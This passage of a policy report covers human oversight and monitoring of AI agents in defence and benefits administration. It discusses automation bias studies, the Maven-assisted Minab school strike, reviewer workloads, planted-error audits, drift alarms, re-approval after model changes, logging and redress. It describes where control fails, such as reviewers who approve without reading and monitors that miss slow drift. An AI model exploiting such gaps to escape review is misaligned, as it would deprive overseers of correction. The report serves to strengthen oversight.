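| Nobody uses it to select targets | The absence of a link to targeting systems, refusals in tests, and the inspector's reading of the logs | Officers may word a request in a way that no tester tried, and the inspector finds this only afterwards | Partly supported |
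| Every proposal leaves each unit adequate medical supplies for its task | Medical officers' ratings of proposals in the test scenarios | None that holds for a new operation | Not supported |

The claim about medical supplies fails because testers have no reliable way to recognise a correct answer. Whether supplies are adequate depends on how many casualties a unit will suffer, which nobody knows in advance. Medical officers can rate the agent's proposals for a past operation, but they may disagree with each other, and the next operation may produce different injuries. Another 30,000 runs would give a more precise measure of the agent's agreement with these officers, but would not settle their disagreements or show how well the agent would handle different injuries.

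The headquarters can support the narrower claim that no proposal reaches the staff if it would take a unit below the stock level its chief medical officer has set for the current task. A policy check can enforce this as long as the stock reports are right. The commander's order still requires adequate supplies, so a medical officer also has to judge each proposal that affects them. The commander accepts the remaining risk by name, until a stated date. If no medical officer is available to do this, the headquarters should limit the agent to fuel and keep it away from any vehicle that carries medical supplies.

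## Keeping human decision-makers in effective charge

The supply agent's assurance case did not establish whether officers check messages carefully before approving them. Both deploying bodies rely on such checks for the actions that could do the most harm. How well a check works depends on what the person can see, how much time they have, and whether they are free to refuse.

### Three forms of oversight

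A human can approve each of the agent's actions before it takes effect, supervise the agent and retain the power to stop it, or set limits in advance and let the agent work within them. People often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

| Form of oversight | What the human must know | Time needed | What the human can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The evidence for this action, and what happens if it is wrong | Enough to read the evidence, every time | Everything about the action |
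| Supervising with power to stop | What the agent is doing, what it will probably do next, and what a fault looks like | Enough to notice a fault, understand it and step in | Later actions, and earlier ones only if they are reversible |
| Setting limits in advance | How the agent behaves across the cases it may meet | Days or weeks beforehand, and none during the run | The limits for the next run |

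Supervision fails when the agent acts faster than its supervisor can respond. If an agent defending a network acts every two seconds, and an officer needs 30 seconds to notice a fault and stop it, the agent takes 15 more actions in that time. Richard and colleagues report that the time available is one of the best predictors of how well people take over from an automated system, and often a better predictor than their experience. More automation improves routine work but makes recovery from failures worse, because the supervisor first has to work out what has been happening.

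In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) wants armed forces to rely more on limits set in advance. Commanders would give agents their intent, as they do with subordinates, and take responsibility for every risk. Nichols runs dozens of agents this way at home, where they search for underpriced computer hardware even when he is unreachable. A mistake there costs him some money, so his experience is weak evidence for agents that handle weapons or welfare payments.

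Most organisations that use agents rely heavily on people to check the agents' work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice, even when other evidence contradicts it. In 2003, two accidents with American Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. The causes included faults in the software that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and an established habit of relying on the automatic settings.

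In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each participant did this ten times, with seven or ten seconds for each initial decision. Most participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst that was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer before the next round.

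People who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate was about 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those with some background, and 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was correct, so these aren't error rates. People with a little knowledge of AI seem to trust it more than those with the least, so a command shouldn't assume that a short introductory course will make its staff more careful. The study didn't include any training, so it can't show what such a course would do.

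Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still being tested, raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which probably reduced its influence. Officers don't have this protection if the recommendation is already on the screen when they open it.

Experiments with officials have had more mixed results. In *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more often than a human expert's, but were more likely to follow either one when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. A further experiment with 1,345 civil servants, conducted shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, did not find this pattern. The researchers suggest that the scandal had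 made officials more alert to discrimination, but that alertness may fade. The comparison between algorithms and human experts also can't rule out that officials overtrust both equally.

Dutch police officers who tried a mock predictive policing system followed its recommendations when these matched their own judgement, according to *‘Just like I thought’*. Explanations did not affect their trust. Such officers may well reject advice that seems absurd to them, but they will miss errors they would have made themselves.

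More recent studies with AI agents used tasks other than casework. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault in that particular work. A ministry therefore can't judge the quality of its checks by asking officials how sure they feel.

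### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 put human reviewers under far more pressure than any experiment. Its main targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. A user can select one, compare the weapons that could hit it and order the strike in the same program. Language models, supplied until now by Anthropic, answer questions and look for patterns. Maven is more a collection of tools than a single agent, but its users face the same problem as anyone who approves an agent's proposals.

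American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, about ten times what CSIS thinks was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

On the first day, 28 February, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts range from 156 to at least 175.

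Accounts of the cause have changed over the year. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had based the coordinates on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school had once been part of the military base next door. Officials then thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people.

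Later reports describe several missed chances to catch the error. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). The platform for developing targets also warned users to re-verify old intelligence. Sources told CNN that staff had ignored these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

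In October, Bloomberg attributed a larger role in the strike to AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it, among other sites, for attack. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

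These reports are compatible. An old record was wrong, Maven passed it on, and the people who could have corrected it didn't. But undue trust and ignored warnings need different remedies. Training about automation bias might help staff who believe a recommendation too readily, but it would do little for staff who dismiss a warning because they are in a hurry. A policy check that blocks any target with out-of-date intelligence would help in both cases, provided nobody could switch it off for speed.

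Nobody has published who approved the target, what that person saw or how long they looked at it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings in late November. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's model, Claude, through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets, but that doesn't show whether Claude had any part in selecting the school.

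### How much time reviewers had

Working continuously for 24 hours, a single reviewer would have had about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets, and twenty reviewers would have had about 29 minutes for each. In American exercises, a targeting cell of roughly twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The number of reviewers at Central Command isn't public.

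Nobody can review targets for 24 hours without a break. If the same 20 people each worked eight hours, the average review time per target would fall to 9.6 minutes. If they had to check each target's identity, its legality and the likely harm to civilians separately, they would have just over three minutes for each check.

The estimate also leaves out things that would have given reviewers more time. Planners can examine fixed targets long before a war, and the school was reportedly already on a target list (Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*). Checks traditionally take place at several levels and can draw on hundreds of analysts, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The pace also fell, settling after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day (Al-Monitor, 2026), which would have given 20 reviewers working continuously between 58 and 96 minutes for each target. These averages don't account for differences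 between targets, since a radar in open desert may take two minutes to check and a building in a town may take hours.

The reviewer needed a recent image of the site or the analyst's note from 2019. More time alone would not have saved the school, because rereading the outdated record for an hour would have led to the same conclusion as reading it for a minute.

### Accountability and saved time

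Many people want a human in the loop because a named person can be questioned, disciplined or tried, and software can't. The law on the use of force also depends on human judgement. These are good reasons to require a human decision, but a person's name on an approval doesn't prove that they decided anything. An officer who has 86 seconds to decide, sees only the software's summary and expects trouble for slowing the campaign has little control over the result. Punishing that officer would not hold the commanders who set the pace accountable. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

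In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) holds the Pentagon responsible and compares Minab with mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. Before the war, Hegseth had scaled back an office that Congress created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, soon after he took over the department (Michigan Public, 2026).

The retired general David Petraeus thinks a human probably made the final decision on Minab, but that has not led to public accountability. Independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, but the public has not yet seen them. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides.

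Fast software can give people more time to think, as its defenders argue, but it can also be used to process more targets. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, an analyst with 100 minutes per target has three minutes for judgement. If software cuts assembly to ten minutes, the analyst can spend 90 minutes on judgement, or a commander can leave judgement at three minutes and ask for nearly eight times as many targets.

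The tenfold rise in targets suggests that much of the saved time went into more strikes, although outsiders can't be sure without staffing numbers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to produce as many potential targets as possible. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without reducing rigour, but gives no measurement of rigour. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in the war. The reply is therefore right about what software makes possible. To get the benefit, a commander has to set a minimum review time before the software arrives and keep to it when the list of targets grows.

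### Design choices that help reviewers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who oversee AI agents gradually lose the skill they need to do so, because they rarely do the task themselves and become worse at judging it. They collect measures that might prevent this, some from earlier research on automation and some of their own. They don't test these measures on agents, so an organisation that adopts them should test whether they work.

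Reviewers need evidence that the agent neither selected nor summarised. They should read it and record a provisional view before they see the agent's recommendation, as Horowitz and Kahn's participants did. This takes longer than glancing at a finished draft, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people may dislike systems that make them think first. The extra time is most worthwhile for actions that are hard to reverse.

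A second person should review a random sample of approved actions without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false earlier verdict can sway an AI judge even when it can inspect the evidence, so a deploying body that uses a model for second reviews should hide the verdict from it too. Earlier comments can contain useful corrections, so the two reviewers should discuss their findings once both have decided. Samples need to be fairly large, because if one approved action in 100 is wrong, a sample of 100 still has a 37% chance of containing no errors.

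Random samples contain few errors when errors are rare, so some organisations may want to plant known errors and count how many reviewers catch. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 70%, but the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. Managers can use such an estimate to detect that someone's attention has fallen sharply, but it is too imprecise for ranking staff. Mitchell and colleagues would give reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse.

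Workload limits have to apply to the agent as well as the staff. Richard and colleagues describe a system that reallocates tasks as units' status changes, so officers must review as many items as it produces and have the least time for each when the situation is busiest. Software can prevent this by making the agent wait when the review queue is full. Rotation and breaks also help, as does regular work without the agent, which maintains the reviewers' own skill.

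Finally, reviewers must be able to say no, which means that they have no target for the number of approvals, they gain nothing personally from approving, and their manager accepts the delay a refusal causes. An approval rate of 99% may mean that the agent is excellent or that nobody is reading what it submits. Planted errors help distinguish the two, because an attentive reviewer of an excellent agent will approve nearly all the real items and still reject the planted ones. The organisation should also record every refusal and the reason for it.

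### Checks and referrals for the benefits agent

Checking 2,000 drafts a week for ten minutes each would take nine officials, and the ministry has three. If each spends five hours a day on checks, the three can handle 450 drafts and letters a week. Ten of those checks go to planted cases and 30 to second reviews, which leaves 410 for real cases. The harness stops the agent at 410, and other claims go through the ministry's existing process.

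For any draft against a claimant, the official first sees the claimant's letters and the original documents, and records a provisional view. Only then does the agent's draft appear. The planted cases copy the errors the ministry fears most:

- a draft that treats silence as an admission;
- an income figure that the agent has estimated;
- a quotation from a payslip that isn't in the file.

All of them concern invented claimants, and the policy check stops them from reaching the payment system or the post. The second reviews include extra adverse decisions, and claims in which a relative writes for the claimant. Where the law allows, the ministry also compares the results across ethnic groups, because officials may be more willing to accept a draft that fits a stereotype.

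Referrals need more care than routine drafts, because they contain the cases the agent couldn't settle. When the 21 days pass without a reply from a claimant, the official shouldn't receive a button marked "approve refusal". The referral should contain:

- the question to decide, which here is whether the letter arrived and why the claimant might not have answered;
- the letter, the mail log and any record of earlier contact, with dates;
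- any facts that are missing or contradict each other;
- the possible next steps, including a phone call or more time;
- what happens if nobody answers the referral, which is that the payment continues.

A referral may take 30 minutes instead of ten. If 60 of the week's items are referrals, the officials can handle 290 items in total instead of 410. An agent that refers too many claims uses up the officials' time, but if it refers too few, it presents difficult claims as routine. Accuracy alone doesn't show how well an agent chooses which claims to refer. In one test that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. The ministry should therefore compare agents on how much review they need as well as on accuracy.

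An official may reject any draft, ask for more evidence or give the claimant more time. A manager who disagrees has to read the file and take the decision under their own name. If one official is ill, the agent's weekly limit falls by a third. Existing payments continue, but new claimants wait longer for their first payment, so the ministry trains two more officials as a reserve.

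## Monitoring, re-approval and redress after deployment

Officials who check drafts one at a time can catch a bad one, but they may not notice the agent slowly getting worse. Their checks also don't help claimants whose cases went wrong earlier. The deploying body therefore needs a routine for monitoring the agent, stopping it, re-approving it and repairing any harm.

### From limited release to suspension

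The benefits ministry could begin with 50 drafts a week from one office, with two officials checking each. It would move to 300 a week only if these drafts met a standard it had set beforehand.

Before the limited release, testers run the agent repeatedly from an identical start to measure how much its behaviour normally varies. The release then provides a baseline from real work: how many actions the policy check blocks, how many claims the agent refers, how often the model refuses a task and how often officials reject its drafts.

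Suppose the check normally blocks 2% of drafts, or about six of 300 a week. Chance alone would produce 14 or more blocks in a week only about once in six years, so the ministry can set an alarm at 14 or more. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would take about three weeks on average to go off. A week with no blocks would also be suspicious, because the check may have stopped working.

Refusals also matter. If a supplier tightens a filter, the supply agent may start refusing to process reports that mention ammunition, and staff would then receive proposals based on incomplete stock figures.

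Some monitoring software recalculates the normal range from recent weeks, which can hide a slow change. If the share of claims that the agent refers falls by half a percentage point a month, from 15% to 9% in a year, no single month looks unusual. Richard and colleagues recommend pairing such software with a fixed reference. One option is to keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and regularly give it and the deployed agent the same sample of live work.

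Statistical alarms suit blocked actions, which harm nobody, but a single confirmed breach of a mission-critical constraint should suspend the action concerned. Software can sometimes do this immediately. In the Government of Canada's case study, the service agent pauses automatically if it tries to close a ticket. Richard and colleagues call the choice of thresholds a primary unresolved issue, so any ministry's thresholds are partly guesswork, and it should revise them with experience.

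A ministry can run a drill in which it stops the agent from outside. The Canadian guide suggests measuring the time to pause the agent, the time to fix the fault and the number of affected cases.

Once the agent stops, people have to do its work. If deciding a claim by hand takes 40 minutes, the ministry's three officials and two reserves, each working five hours a day on claims, can decide about 187 a week instead of 300. New claimants without income should come first, and proposed reductions can wait. A headquarters might prefer a second agent as its fallback, but if both agents use the same model, one fault can disable both.

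Investigators then preserve the logs, find the affected cases and establish the cause. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should judge the retest, and the agent should return to service through another limited release.

### Changes that end an approval

Canada's guide tells departments to reassess an agent when its tools, data sources, permissions, scope or legal framework change. A new model or a new group of users can alter the agent's behaviour just as much. The amount of retesting should depend on what the change could affect.

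| Change | What happens to the approval | Retesting |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | It ends for every action that depends on the model's behaviour | The full set of runs and attacks, and a new baseline |
| New tool or wider permission | The agent continues without it | The tool's side effects, its combinations with existing tools, and attacks through it |
| New data source or format | It ends for runs that use the data | A legal check, hidden instructions, and runs with and without the new data |
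| Changed rule | Affected actions pause | Cases on either side of the new line, plus full scenarios if the rule relies on the model |
| New mission or type of claim | It ends for the new work | New scenarios and a new limited release; limits enforced by access rights need only a brief check |
| New user group | It ends for that group | Their wording, languages and clearances, and whether their reviewers catch planted errors |

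Changes can also come without notice, like the one that altered a model's answers on the spacecraft statute between March and April 2026. Having the harness run a fixed set of test tasks every night would help detect them. An agent's memory also keeps changing, so its approval should expire after a set period, perhaps a year. Adding an agent to a group reopens the approval of the whole group.

Hegseth's January strategy calls for new commercial models to be available within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for this work. Checking 3,000 runs takes 250 hours, which would occupy two full-time people for about 24 days and leave six for test attacks, security approval and fixing any faults. Collecting live evidence takes longer. At 40 runs a day, the supply agent would need 75 days to reach 3,000. After 30 days, 1,200 runs without a breach would support a breach rate below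 0.25%, but not the 0.1% in its assurance case.

However, the target only requires the new model to be available. A headquarters can have it on its network by day 30 and keep the supply agent on the old model until the tests are complete, provided its contract keeps the old version running. If a commander orders an immediate switch anyway, the agent should no longer be allowed to take any action for which the main safeguard is the model's own good behaviour.

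### How regulators handle changing devices and aircraft

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, lets manufacturers obtain approval for some device changes in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer applying to sell an AI-enabled device includes a plan that describes the intended changes and how it will develop, validate and introduce them. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that changes covered by an authorised plan need no new application, while others may still need one.

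Aviation regulators base software requirements on the worst effect a fault could have. Under DO-178C, the software standard that American and European regulators accept, a program whose failure could crash an aircraft must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for one whose failure would have only a minor effect. Engineers who change certified software have to trace which other parts the change affects and retest them.

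A deploying body should treat a wider permission for an AI agent as seriously as new code, as the Boeing 737 MAX illustrates. Boeing's early safety analysis described flight-control software that could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. The version in service could move it by 2.5 degrees, and this software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

The aviation approach works for an agent's tools, permissions and coded rules, because engineers can trace their effects. It works badly for a new model, which may differ from the old one in ways nobody can list. The FDA's approach is closer to what a ministry needs for model updates, but it relies on device manufacturers designing their own changes and being able to describe them. A ministry can't describe the changes in a supplier's next model, so its plan should specify the tests that any new version must pass.

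### What a log must hold

After an incident, investigators have to reconstruct who authorised an action, under which rule and on what information. For a letter the benefits agent sent, they would need the following.

| Question | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The agent's identity, the person who set the task, the approving official, their authority on that date and the time of approval |
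| Under which rule? | The versions of the delegation policy and coded rules, the policy check's result and any exception |
| On what information? | Each record the agent read, its source, age and contents at the time, and what the official's screen showed |
| What produced the action? | The model version, instructions, memory, tool calls and results |
| What happened next? | The posting record, later corrections, and other systems that received the information |

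A complete record lets investigators replay a run with the same inputs. The replay shows how the recorded set-up behaves, but can't recreate anything the harness didn't capture.

Under the Canadian guide, logs would record the type of information passed to a tool, and the actual values only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires them. This protects privacy, but a tribunal can't tell from an entry reading "monthly income" whether the agent used £900 or £1,900. The ministry can keep two linked records: an ordinary log with reference numbers, and a sealed store of the values, which named investigators may open if they record their reason. It should keep the values beyond the deadline for appeals only if a case is still open.

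Explanations can also expose personal information. For example, the agent's reasoning about one claimant may include a former partner's earnings. The DTA advises agencies to use an auditable record of the decision where there is a risk of such exposure. In the United States, a GAO review found that, as of January 2026, OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

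Classification meant to protect an operation can also hide a mistake. On a secret network, the headquarters therefore needs investigators with the right clearance, and it should prepare an account for outsiders that gives the sequence of events without revealing positions or sources.

### Redress for claimants and for military harm

A claimant first needs a notice that states the decision, how to challenge it, its date and the evidence. The notice should also disclose that an agent drafted the decision, since an error by the agent may affect other people. The official who made the decision has to explain it. On appeal, a different official or a tribunal should read the evidence before seeing the draft, and the claimant should be able to obtain the relevant part of the log.

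FedScoop found that in April 2026 the public inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of the State Department's two remaining high-impact AI uses. A process may exist without being listed there, but affected people would struggle to find it.

Many people never appeal, so a ministry that finds a systematic error has to look for other cases itself. British law allows a ministry to revise a benefit decision at any time if an official error caused it. Repayment may not cover the whole loss, since a family may have borrowed money or lost its home in the meantime. The Dutch government offered recognised victims of the childcare benefits affair at least €30,000 each before it assessed their individual losses. This helped some families sooner, but the assessments have taken years.

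People harmed by military action usually have weaker rights. A state that breaks the law of armed conflict owes compensation, but generally to another state, and victims can rarely claim it in court themselves. The United States may also make condolence payments without admitting fault. After American forces struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, they offered $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. Such payments require no finding about what went wrong, so the force needs a separate investigation to establish that.

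That investigation should begin with an immediate order to preserve the agent's logs and copies of what officers saw. Its leader should come from outside the command that set the pace of the operation. People outside the force, including families and aid workers, need a way to report harm without having to know which unit or system caused it.

The supply agent could harm its own side, for example through a bad reallocation that leaves a unit without blood. American soldiers generally can't sue their government for injuries that arise from their service, so the force's own investigation may be the only way to establish what happened.

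### Public registers and oversight in secret

Britain publishes records of government algorithms under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a ministerial answer by Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*. Departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all in-scope tools they had identified by March 2025. The *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* article counts 125 records, but the target excluded public bodies attached to departments. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus* later counted 136 records from 73 bodies.

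The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows these bodies to withhold details of an algorithmic tool that could endanger safety, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people cheat the system. These exemptions are reasonable, although the last could cover much of what a person accused of benefit fraud would want to know. A claimant also can't learn from a register whether the tool affected her own case.

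Detail can be missing even when nothing is formally secret. The US Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory had the required information but little about how the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

The public inventory leaves out the Department of Defense, so outsiders depend on people with access. Inspectors can read logs and question staff. Auditors can compare many programmes, but usually only recommend changes. Courts can order a remedy and sometimes examine secret evidence in closed hearings, but only if somebody brings a case. People who never learn that an agent flagged them won't bring one. Legislatures can change the law or withhold money if they learn of the problem. None of these bodies can fully replace the others, and all of them need the agency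 to keep records.

### What audits found in 2025 and 2026

American audits repeatedly found missing records. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four of five AI cases in an inspector general's audit of the tax service had no documentation of their testing. Managers said they had checked the data but had not made documentation a priority. They may well have checked it, but an appeal tribunal can't examine an undocumented test. The tax service promised that by November 2026, seven months after the government's deadline, it would finish its impact assessments for high-impact AI already in use.

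NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed unfinished monitoring procedures and no completed independent review. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency's inspector general called for better classification of such uses.

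Military oversight was also short of staff. GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, examined how the Pentagon applies its responsible AI principles. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in summer 2025 about one AI use each. Seven expected the system's outputs to be monitored continuously after deployment, and three didn't know whether they would be (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). Ten cases can't represent the whole department, but not knowing whether a system will be monitored is a basic failure in any of them.

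The department had counted 378 AI uses, and officials thought the true number was higher. By then its staff had begun building agents by the hundred thousand, so a three-person central office can't examine each one. The office's best option is to set the rules for monitoring and inspect a sample, while each command is responsible for its own agents.

In April 2026, GAO found that four agencies, including the Defense Department, weren't ready to use a common repository to share lessons from buying AI, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026).

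### An incident with the benefits agent

On Monday 4 May, the tax authority starts listing back pay on a separate line in its income records. The ministry's data team treats this as a format change and doesn't tell the agent's owner. Under the benefits statute, wages count in the month someone earned them, but the agent starts counting back pay in the month the employer paid it.

The agent sends claimants its evidence, waits 21 days and saves the first wrong reductions on 25 May. The policy check allows them because every amount matches the tax record. That week, 43 drafts go against claimants, which is above the normal 30 but below the alarm level of 46.

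On Wednesday 3 June, an official doing a second review notices that a woman has lost £210 a month because of wages she earned the previous autumn. The agent's owner checks ten other recent reductions, finds the same mistake in two, and that afternoon suspends all drafts that use income records. Staff take over those claims, and investigators stop the routine deletion of logs.

The logs show that the agent had read the line marked as back pay, while the officials' screen showed only a monthly total. Investigators apply Causal Analysis using System Theory, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. This method looks for causes across the whole system, so the investigators examine the data team's decision and the design of the screen as well as the model.

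The ministry searches every file since 4 May, because searching only the reductions since 25 May would miss some victims. The check identifies a decision against a claimant by comparing the draft with an existing payment. New claimants have no existing payment, so wrongly low first awards could have gone through without the 21-day wait. The ministry finds 20 wrong reductions and nine first awards that were too low. Staff working by hand had misread the same line in six more cases.

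The ministry restores the 20 reduced payments at once, before it finishes reviewing them. An official then corrects all 35 decisions and pays what the ministry owes. Each claimant receives a letter with the wrong and corrected figures, an explanation of the agent's role in the error, an offer to consider losses such as bank charges, and details of how to appeal. Officials phone anyone who doesn't reply. They also cancel any debts the errors caused and correct the figures they sent to local housing offices.

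The ministry changes the check so that it sends every file with back pay to an official and counts a first award below the amount claimed as a decision against the claimant. The screen now shows each line of income. Testers run 300 new cases with back pay and find no breach, which is evidence that the breach rate for such cases is below 1%. This evidence is too weak to let the agent handle back pay without the new referral rule, but strong enough to resume drafting with the rule in place. The agent restarts at 50 drafts a week, and the ministry adds the 35 files, with names removed, to the test set and the planted cases.
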